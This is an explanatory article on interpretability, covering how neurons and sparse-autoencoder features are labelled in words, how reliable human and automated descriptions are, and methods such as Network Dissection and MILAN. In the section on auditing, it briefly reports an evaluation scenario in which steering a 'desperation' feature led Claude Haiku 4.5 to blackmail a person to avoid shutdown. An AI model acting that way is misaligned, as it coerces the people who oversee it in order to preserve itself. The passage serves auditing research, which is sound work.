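# Natural-language descriptions of neurons and learned features: who writes them, how reliable they are, and when they are causal

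## Neurons, features and what a description of them claims

Natural-language descriptions of neurons and features are short phrases, such as "years between 2000 and 2003" or "patches of grass near animals", that researchers attach to the internal parts of a neural network to record what each part responds to or does. This work is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. People wrote the first descriptions, but models have written most of them since 2022. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the current method to a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model.

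### Neurons, channels, directions and learned features

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and a neuron is one entry in such a list. The neuron's activation on a given input is a weighted sum of the earlier numbers, passed through a simple fixed function. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for entries in the middle of the feed-forward (or MLP) blocks. Feldhus and Kopf count such a neuron as firing when its activation is positive, while others use a higher threshold. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a neuron has a new activation at every token. For example, its activation might be near zero at "pizza" and high at "2001".

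Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small detector at every position in the picture. Each detector, called a channel, produces a grid of activations. Researchers can average the grid to get a single number per image, as *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) does, or keep the grid to see which part of the picture activated the channel. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a labelling system called MILAN, describes a convolutional unit in a scene-classification network that fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass with no animals nearby.

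A direction is a set of weights, one for each neuron in a layer. For instance, neuron 12 might have a weight of 1, neuron 40 a weight of -0.5, and all the others a weight of 0. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its weight and adding the results gives one number per input, like a single neuron's activation, and that number may track a recognisable concept even where no single neuron does. A neuron is the simplest direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for every other neuron.

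How would anyone find the useful recipes among infinitely many? One popular answer is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If x stands for the layer's activations, the SAE produces an approximation

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction and each f(x) is the activation of the corresponding SAE feature: a weighted sum of x plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, and the penalty drives most of them to zero on any given input.

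In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. Together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations, so the features, and any descriptions of them, miss up to 35 per cent. The best-known feature fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fires on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages and on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

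Some researchers use "feature" for any of these objects, and others use it only for SAE dictionary entries. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the clearer term "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input, such as a neuron, channel, direction or SAE feature.

### Exemplars

The usual evidence for a description is the unit's exemplars, the inputs on which it fires most strongly. A researcher can collect them without understanding the network, by running a large body of images or text through the model, recording the unit's activation on each item and keeping those with the highest activations. The exemplar set is {x : f(x) > η}, where f(x) is the activation on input x and η is a threshold. MILAN sets η at the unit's 99th percentile and uses 15 images, each with a mask over the region where the unit fired. Templeton and colleagues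 show passages from a feature's top 20, shaded token by token. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that favours the highest activations but includes a few examples from lower in the range.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) already treats searching for the images that maximise a unit's activation as established practice. In one of its own examples, the handwritten digits that most activate a unit share a round stroke in the lower half.

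Exemplars do not fully show what a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) points out that if a unit fires on a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone cannot show whether the bird or the branch matters, and the collection may contain no branch without a bird. The strongest responses can also be unrepresentative of the rest. For example, the Golden Gate feature fires on other San Francisco landmarks at low activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest Claude dictionary gave no exemplars at all because they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

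### Polysemantic units, ablation and steering

A unit is polysemantic when it fires on several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, which suggests that it wasn't detecting some subtle visual trait that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* proposes that this happens because of superposition, in which a network spreads one concept over many neurons so that it can store more concepts than it has neurons. If that is right, a one-phrase description of a neuron will often fail. SAEs were appealing largely because their units might each have a single meaning.

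Researchers again dispute whether neurons deserve this reputation. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the *Zoom In* researchers, reversed position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the field had misread its canonical examples, and blamed the apparent mess on faults in InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had earlier found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

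Part of the disagreement comes from whether researchers examine a neuron's inputs or its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name John to the model's output. The existing description of the neuron's inputs does not include that name. When Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output, they found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. This result is compatible with neurons being highly polysemantic in their inputs.

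Two kinds of experiment recur in this literature. One is ablation, which means switching a unit off, or fixing it at its average value, to see what changes. Researchers can ablate many units at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, took a model that routes each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks, and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as model size increased, but the number per token grew about twentyfold, which makes reading them all harder.

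Steering is the opposite intervention, in which researchers force a unit to a high value and observe the output. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its natural maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

### Fixed labels and open descriptions

Early automatic methods chose each label from a list. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image networks, used pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and colours. It gave each unit the concept whose marked regions best overlapped the regions where the unit fired. The advantage is that "dog" is defined by the regions people marked "dog", and anyone can recompute the overlap score.

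However, the method can only find concepts that somebody thought to put on the list. *Zoom In* describes a family of units that fire when one side of their field of view holds fine detail and the other side is smooth. These units at first baffled Olah and colleagues, who later concluded that they help locate the edges of objects against a blurred background. Probably nobody would have put that on a list of concepts beforehand. Free text can also express relations, such as grass *near animals*, and fine distinctions. MILAN described one unit as "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent in the fixed vocabularies of the older methods.

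Free text lacks a settled meaning to check against. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) write in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that "the explanations often need their own explanations", and they give the example "years between 2000 and 2003". English usage varies on whether this includes 2000 and 2003 themselves, and they chose to include both. On their reading, the description also covers the phrase "the year before 2002", because it refers to 2001, and by the same logic it covers an infinite set of strings. For an experiment they might use only four, "2000" to "2003", and they warn that the exact choice of strings is an important detail of the test.

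So when an open description fails a check, the description may be wrong about the unit, or the tester may have read it differently from whoever wrote it. A failed check of a listed label doesn't have this ambiguity.

### Three claims in one phrase

Ambiguity about what a description claims is a bigger problem than vague wording. Even if everyone agreed on what "years" means, a researcher who labels a neuron "years" could be making any of three claims.

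The simplest claim is that the neuron fires on years. Huang and colleagues interpret this strictly, to mean that the neuron should activate on all strings that refer to a year and on no others. You can check this from the neuron's activations, without intervening on the model. Oikarinen and colleagues note that most published descriptions are of this kind, describing which inputs activate a neuron.

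A different claim is that firing pushes the model's output towards something related to years. Exemplars cannot establish this, since they show only what came before the neuron fired. A neuron that responds to years might make another year more likely as the next word, but it might just as easily promote month names or the closing bracket that tends to follow a date in a citation.

Another claim is that the model relies on the neuron when it reasons about years. Given the words "The year after 2023 is", a competent model continues with 2024. If the neuron carries the year in that calculation, changing the neuron's value should change the answer. Huang and colleagues call a unit that meets this condition a causal mediator of the concept, and they distinguish information a network merely encodes from information it uses.

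*Scaling Monosemanticity* separates what one feature responds to from how it affects the model's output. The feature fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on other faults, such as division by zero. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it responds to errors in code, but noted that these observations did not yet show its effect. To test the effect, they set the feature to three times its maximum activation while the model processed a correct program, and the model produced an error message. This supports a claim about output, but does not by itself show that the model uses the feature when it processes a real bug, because the experiment switched the feature on in a program with no error.

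*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, draws the same distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, be useful for steering it, or mediate the model's judgement of it, and each claim needs its own test. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A unit may track a concept closely without affecting the answer. Forcing a unit to activate may change the output by a route the model does not normally use. A model may also use a unit yet perform just as well when a researcher ablates it, because other units carry the same information.

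### Uses

One practical reason to write descriptions is that there are too many units for a person to inspect one by one. At one minute per unit and eight hours a day, it would take 640 working days to inspect GPT-2 XL's neurons and nearly 70,000 to inspect the features in the largest Claude dictionary. If each unit has a short, searchable description, a researcher can go straight to the few that are relevant to a question.

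Which of the claims has to be true depends on the use. Monitoring mostly requires a reliable link between unit and input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons with the help of exemplars, automated descriptions and readouts of what each neuron adds to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Editing also requires that the model rely on the unit, since deleting it otherwise accomplishes nothing. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, deleting units that responded to writing in images made a classifier more robust on pictures where the writing was a misleading clue to the answer.

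Auditing, the search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a finished model, may need all three. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work on several features related to "desperation" in the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The test was a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns it will soon be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model ordinarily refused to take part. Steering with one feature led it to blackmail, while steering with the others had no effect, even though one of them had similar exemplars and promoted similar words. An auditor relying on the usual descriptions would have had little basis for choosing which of these two similar features to watch.

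## Descriptions written by people

In one of the earliest attempts to label units in bulk, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to look at pictures. The network, Places-CNN, had learned to sort 2.4 million pictures into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether it had also learned to detect objects such as beds and paintings, which it had not been taught to recognize.

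They collected each unit's exemplars from a set of 200,000 pictures. To find which part of a picture mattered, they covered a small patch of it, recorded how much the activation changed, and repeated this in about 5,000 positions. They used the results to estimate how large an area each unit responds to, so that they could crop every picture to the region where the unit fired.

A worker saw 60 of these cut-down pictures for one unit. The worker typed a word or phrase for what the pictures had in common, marked the ones that didn't fit, and placed the label in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Workers could type anything, because Zhou and colleagues thought a list of allowed answers might hide interesting properties. The set also included three planted pictures with strongly negative scores, and workers could not submit the form until they had marked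 all three as misfits.

For about 60 per cent of the units in each layer, the worker kept more than three quarters of the pictures. The share of pictures kept measures how well a unit's strongest pictures match a label that the same worker has just written for them, so it can't reveal that a label is too broad. If a unit fires only on one kind of lamp, a worker who types "lamp" will keep every picture, and no picture will show that the unit ignores other kinds. Zhou and colleagues found six lamp units in the last convolutional layer, each responding to a particular type of lamp.

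They also checked the units on other pictures, comparing the regions where each unit fired with outlines people had already drawn around the objects in 8,220 photographs. Many units picked out their object well.

### Labels from a fixed list

Three years later, several of the same researchers turned that comparison into the labelling method itself. This was Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built on a collection of pictures called Broden. Because people had already marked these pictures, nobody had to look at the unit. The method tests each unit against 1,197 concepts. It counts a unit as firing wherever its activation is in the top 0.5 per cent of all the values it takes across the collection. For each concept it then computes

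IoU = (area where the unit fires and the concept is present) / (area where either is true)

summed over the pictures. IoU stands for "intersection over union". Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This is a low bar. If the unit fires on 1,000 pixels and the concept also covers 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77.

Bau and colleagues then asked people to check the labels. Each rater saw a phrase and 15 pictures that highlighted the regions where a unit fired, and said whether the phrase described most of those regions. Raters first judged the human labels from Zhou and colleagues' study, and a unit counted as interpretable if they accepted its label. For those units only, Bau and colleagues measured how often raters accepted Network Dissection's label, and how often a second group of raters accepted the human one.

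| Layer | Units whose human label raters accepted | Second group accepted the human label | Raters accepted Network Dissection's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The last two columns make both kinds of label look better than they are, because they leave out the 36 per cent of units on which people did not agree. Network Dissection did worst in the first layer, where Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what many units responded to. People agreed most in the last layer. Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on shapes and textures.

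Many of the disagreements between Network Dissection and the human labels arise because the method can only choose from a fixed list of concepts. It labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both phrases may fit the images that activate the unit most strongly, but only "horizontal lines" predicts that it will also respond to a window blind. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that Network Dissection matched most closely to "cat", but that appeared to detect whiskers pointing left.

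*Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as single units. This encouraged the suspicion that people, or a long enough list of concepts, will find a match for anything. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of one layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of different concepts that Network Dissection could match fell by 80 per cent, which shows that the labels depend on something particular to the units.

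Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, joined entries from the same list with AND, OR and NOT. They couldn't try every formula, so their program kept the ten best found so far, extended each with another concept, and repeated. In a scene classifier, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. One unit that Network Dissection had labeled "bullring" fired on various sports grounds, including pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, but not football fields.

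People still had to interpret the formulas. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the judgement required a concept that the formula did not contain. For example, the pictures for the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all show vertical rails, which nobody had marked in Broden.

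They also described neurons in a model that decides whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, with formulas built from a list of words and parts of speech. Several neurons followed crude rules, such as firing when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. The better a formula described a neuron, the *less* accurate the model was when that neuron fired (a correlation of −0.60), so a neuron that is easy to describe may be following a bad rule. In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

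### Experts and the curve detectors

Crowd workers spend seconds on a unit, while researchers in the Circuits project, published in the online journal *Distill*, spent months on ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. They called these neurons curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the label, only one of which relies on the usual inspection of exemplars.

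In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined in detail much of the evidence for a neuron called 3b:379. Many of the pictures that activate it most strongly show clocks, so exemplars alone could have misled them. To test whether clocks or curves mattered, they calculated what each neuron in the previous layer contributed, by multiplying its activation by the weight connecting it to 3b:379, and found that the contributions came from the curves.

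Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each one. The images came from the whole range of activations, including zero. When the group compared the labels with the activations, the categories separated cleanly. But after staring at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. Some images marked as unrelated did contain subtle curves.

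The sorting also exposed a weakness in the label. The neuron fires on only 11 per cent of inputs, usually weakly, and it fired weakly or not at all on most of the images that Cammarata classed as curves. The article attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. Its preferred measure weights each activation by its size, and by that measure curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the neuron's total activity. That supports the label, but if the label is right, the other 45 per cent has to come from labelling errors and misfiring.

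For more control, the researchers generated drawings of curves at every angle and radius. The best of these raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the corner became rounder. These results are what you would expect of a curve detector, though barely visible changes to a drawing could also move the activation by several standard deviations.

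The most unusual evidence came from the network's weights. Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds its curve detectors from smaller curve and line detectors in earlier layers, and found that later neurons use the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. They then made replacement curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the replacements behaved much like the original neurons. A wrong description would probably have failed this test, but they did not rule out that some rare second kind of input also makes the neurons fire.

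This sort of study can distinguish between labels that fit the exemplars equally well. The neurons from the previous section that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other often fire at the edges of objects, so someone looking at their exemplars might reasonably label them "object edges". *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the project, points out that they also fire where the texture changes but there is no edge. Its tests use drawn patterns with high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other.

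Expert labels are still partly subjective. The exemplars for 4a:406, a neuron in the next layer, show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles rather than a curve detector with odd extra responses, and they give it as an example of how subjective this work can be.

The Circuits researchers expected the curve family to take a week, but it took longer. Nobody can study every neuron that closely, and they didn't try. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorts the network's first 1,056 neurons into families, and grew out of Chris Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on each neuron. Some got only a few minutes, while others were covered in whole articles. The overview describes the families as "ad-hoc, human defined" and expresses low confidence in some of them. An expert's label therefore tells you little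 unless you also know which tests the expert ran.

### Reading text instead of pictures

Exemplars of a language model's neurons are passages of text, and seeing what they share can take some knowledge of language. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had graduate students in language processing look for the shared patterns. The researchers randomly picked ten of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each of the model's 16 layers, 160 in all.

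For each neuron, a student read the 25 sentence openings on which it fired most strongly, each cut off at the word where the neuron fired. The student looked for patterns that occurred in at least three openings, described each pattern, and noted which openings contained it. The student also had to class each pattern as shallow, meaning repeated words, or semantic, meaning a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the openings fitted at least one pattern. One neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 on military passages ending in "base" or "bases", one in layer 13 on unfinished time ranges such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 on text about television programmes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns became more common from layer 10.

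The students found a pattern for all 160 neurons, but the threshold was low, at three openings out of 25. Only one student looked at each neuron, so the study has no measure of agreement between students. Geva and colleagues argue that a pattern would be unlikely to appear three times in random sentences. Giving the students some random sets would test that directly. The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which makes it harder to justify describing a neuron in one phrase, although some of the patterns may have been closely related.

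The split between shallow and semantic patterns has better support, because Geva and colleagues also tested it without the students. They took 1,600 other neurons, removed one word at a time from the 50 texts that most activated each neuron, and measured the change in activation. Removing the last word mattered less in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons respond more to topics than to particular endings.

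### MILANNOTATIONS

The largest of these collections is MILANNOTATIONS, which *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced as training data for MILAN. Ordinary image captions were unsuitable because each describes the whole scene in a single picture, while a unit's description must state what parts of many pictures have in common.

The dataset covers 20,272 units from seven vision models. Four are classifiers. AlexNet and ResNet152 each have one version trained on pictures of objects (ImageNet) and one trained on scenes (Places365). Two more are versions of BigGAN, which generates pictures. The last is DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, for which the dataset includes the first 100 neurons in each of 12 layers.

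Each unit got descriptions from three Mechanical Turk workers, for a total of about 60,000. Each worker saw the unit's 15 masked exemplars and was asked to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions. The instructions warned that these regions "might show several different things". Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 per cent, and had to pass a short test in which they chose the best description for each of two neurons from a model outside the dataset. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid eight cents.

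The researchers measured agreement among the three descriptions of each unit with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by similarity of meaning, so that "car" and "vehicle" count as close. The averages ran from 0.17 for ResNet152 to 0.27 for AlexNet, both trained on scenes. Values this low come from the rescaled version of BERTScore, in which unrelated texts score around 0 and identical texts score 1.

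These scores are low, but some of the disagreement is only about detail. Three workers described one unit as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". The descriptions of another unit were incompatible. They were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", and someone who believed the last one would not expect the unit to fire on a chain.

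Workers described a third unit as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". The first worker named the things in the pictures, and the last named a shape they share. If the last is right, the unit should also fire on bicycle spokes, which a reader could not predict from the first description. People tend to describe objects because objects have names, as the raters in *Network Dissection* had already suggested. They can describe other properties when the pictures show few objects they can name. In the AlexNet trained on objects, adjectives made up 24 per cent of the words for the first layer but only 10 per cent for the fifth.

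Low agreement is a serious problem when researchers treat the dataset as ground truth. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared labelling methods by how closely their output resembled MILANNOTATIONS. Giving every neuron the same label, "depictions", scored higher than all of them. The paper suggests that this was due to noise and disagreement among the annotators, and concludes that the dataset is unreliable as ground truth. The scoring method is probably also partly responsible, because a vague word is slightly similar to any description, while a precise description scores lower whenever the annotator chose different words.

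### Cost and evidence

On these figures, the whole dataset cost under $5,000 at eight cents per description and took about 500 hours of work. At the same rate, three descriptions for every feature in the largest Claude dictionary would cost over $8 million, and each would still be only a guess from 15 pictures or passages.

Annotators see only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and adding more annotators would not fix this because they would all see the same images. For this reason, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) objects to the common practice of judging machine descriptions by their similarity to human ones, which tests only whether a description fits those images. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* acknowledges this limitation and calls its own descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy".

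One remedy is to have people judge descriptions and to show them a wider range of inputs. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses this approach to estimate how well a description fits a neuron's activations across all inputs. Most randomly drawn inputs would give a rater little information, so the method picks the most informative ones and corrects for that selection, which cuts the cost about thirtyfold. A statistical model of raters' mistakes then reduces the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. These savings make human checking affordable for a sample of units, though a person or a model still has to write the descriptions.

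Experts can go beyond exemplars, but they still depend on what their tools show them. In his 2026 essay, Cammarata describes a language-model neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It often fired because the next word would be "boat", but the analysis tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. The students in Geva and colleagues' study could have missed the same kind of pattern, because they read sentences cut off at the point of firing.

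People can also misread evidence from weights. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that appeared to pass its signal into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across those neurons for later ones to recover, and the example became the standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. His essay is informal and he presents the idea as a working hypothesis, but if he is right, one of the field's best-known expert readings of a network's weights was wrong, and it took seven years for one of the people who made it to find the mistake.

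## MILAN: a model trained on human descriptions

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Evan Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) on the human descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS so that it could describe units nobody had looked at. According to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, MILAN was the first system to describe vision units by generating text.

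### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN starts from E, the same 15 masked exemplars the crowd workers saw. It uses two probabilities for each candidate description d.

The first, p(d|E), is the probability that a person who saw E would write d, and an image-captioning model estimates it. Ordinary captioning models process different parts of one picture, so Hernandez and colleagues adapted theirs to take 15 pictures at once. An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, drawn from five depths of the classifier to cover colours and textures as well as objects. The masks weight these numbers towards the highlighted regions. A small text-generating network then produces the description word by word, reweighting the 15 pictures for each word.

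The other probability, p(d), is how likely a person would be to write d regardless of the unit. A separate language model estimates this from the text of the annotations alone. "Animals" should get a fairly high p(d) because it suits many units, while "grass near animals" should get a low one.

MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

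This is the logarithm of p(d|E)/p(d), the number of times likelier the description becomes once you have seen the exemplars.

Used in full, the formula tends to produce broken English, because subtracting log p(d) penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore borrowed a fix from earlier work on image captions and gave the penalty a weight, λ, of 0.2:

score(d) = log p(d|E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

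MILAN cannot score every possible string of words, so it uses beam search, which builds descriptions one word at a time and keeps only the 50 that the captioning model rates most probable. MILAN then scores the final 50 and outputs the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a unit fires on grass near animals, and two of the candidates have these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | "animals" | "grass near animals" |
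|---|---|---|
| Probability given the exemplars | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Probability for any unit | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Times likelier given the exemplars | 3 | 150 |
| Weighted score | −0.74 | −0.52 |

A captioning model on its own would pick "animals", which is twice as probable. With natural logarithms, the weighted score is −1.20 + 0.46 = −0.74 for "animals" and −1.90 + 1.38 = −0.52 for "grass near animals". MILAN picks the longer phrase because its score is higher.

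The longer phrase is 100 times rarer than "animals". At a weight of 0.2, its rarity gives it an advantage by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5, so it ranks higher if the exemplars make it at least 40 per cent as probable as "animals". Here it is 50 per cent as probable. With the full penalty, just over 1 per cent would have been enough, which helps explain why the unweighted formula selects odd strings.

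Specific phrases get the bonus because they suit few units, so people seldom write them. But p(d) measures only rarity, so a phrase like "pasture adjoining beasts" would also get a large bonus just for its strange wording. The main protection against this is that the captioning model would be unlikely to include such a phrase among its 50 candidates.

The weighted score does not depend on human annotations. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) applied versions of it using CLIP, a general-purpose model that rates how well a text matches a picture. The method chooses descriptions from a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words, so it cannot compose new phrases as MILAN can.

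### Agreement with annotators

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on an unfamiliar network by leaving it out of the training data, then comparing MILAN's descriptions of that network's units with the human ones. They again measured similarity with BERTScore, and the table includes the annotators' agreement with each other for comparison.

| Network left out | Annotators with each other | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
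|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, objects | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, scenes | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN did better than the captioning model alone on all four networks, though only slightly on the last, so the bonus for specific wording brought its descriptions closer to what people wrote. Mu and Andreas's logical formulas scored between 0.01 and 0.03, partly because formulas aren't worded like human descriptions.

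MILAN's descriptions agreed with the annotators' descriptions better than those agreed with each other. Network Dissection's one-word labels did too on ResNet152. This is more likely because BERTScore gives higher scores to short, common wording, as it did with the label "depictions", than because a one-word label describes a unit better than a person does. MILAN's descriptions of held-out units averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the annotators, and used about 1,000 different words, against 4,600.

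Hernandez and colleagues also tested how well MILAN transfers between kinds of network:

| Training units | Test units | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of one network | the other 10% | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| Networks trained on objects | Networks trained on scenes | 0.30 |
| Networks trained on scenes | Networks trained on objects | 0.33 |
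| Classifiers | Image generators | 0.34 |
| Image generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

The result for the vision transformer is encouraging because its units differ most from those MILAN had seen, yet the score is about as high as for AlexNet. The score drops most for the image generators, from about 0.5 when MILAN was trained on other units from the same generator to 0.34 when it was trained only on classifiers. The gap between the two AlexNet and ResNet152 rows is harder to interpret, because ResNet152 supplies three times as many training units and people agreed less about its units, which makes their descriptions harder to match.

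A stronger captioning model barely helps. In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) used the same annotations to train two newer captioners built on pre-trained language models. Averaged over 13 tests like these, the BERTScore rose from 0.362 for MILAN to between 0.381 and 0.384. This suggests that noise in the annotations, or the score itself, limits the results more than the captioning model does.

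### Three kinds of failure

Hernandez and colleagues published an example of each kind of mistake they noticed.

- MILAN can misidentify something unfamiliar. It described one unit as "noodle dishes" when the exemplars included brass instruments. The human description was "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects".
- It can retreat into vagueness. Where a person wrote "sea life", MILAN wrote "similar color patterns".
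- It can describe the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. A unit that fired on the crowd at sports events got the description "athletes". The masks reduce the influence of the rest of the picture without removing it, which may be why this happens.

MILAN also often names only part of what a polysemantic unit responds to. It left out cupcakes when describing a unit that fires on dog faces and cupcakes. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues, 2024) shows a unit that MILAN described as "roofs and roofs", while an annotator listed the tops of buildings, windows, the middle of a pizza, a shirt sleeve and several other things.

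### Agreement is not accuracy

After MILAN collects a unit's 15 exemplar images, it bases its description on them alone, so high agreement shows only that it describes those images much as people do. Hernandez and colleagues call their agreement tests a "sanity check" of the trained models, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable or useful.

MILAN does much worse when its descriptions are tested against the units' real activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used a separate image-text model to estimate how well each description fitted each of thousands of pictures, then compared those estimates with the unit's activations. In a ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN and 0.12 for Network Dissection. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the figures were 0.16 and 0.20. Network Dissection scored higher on both networks, although MILAN had clearly beaten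 it on agreement with people.

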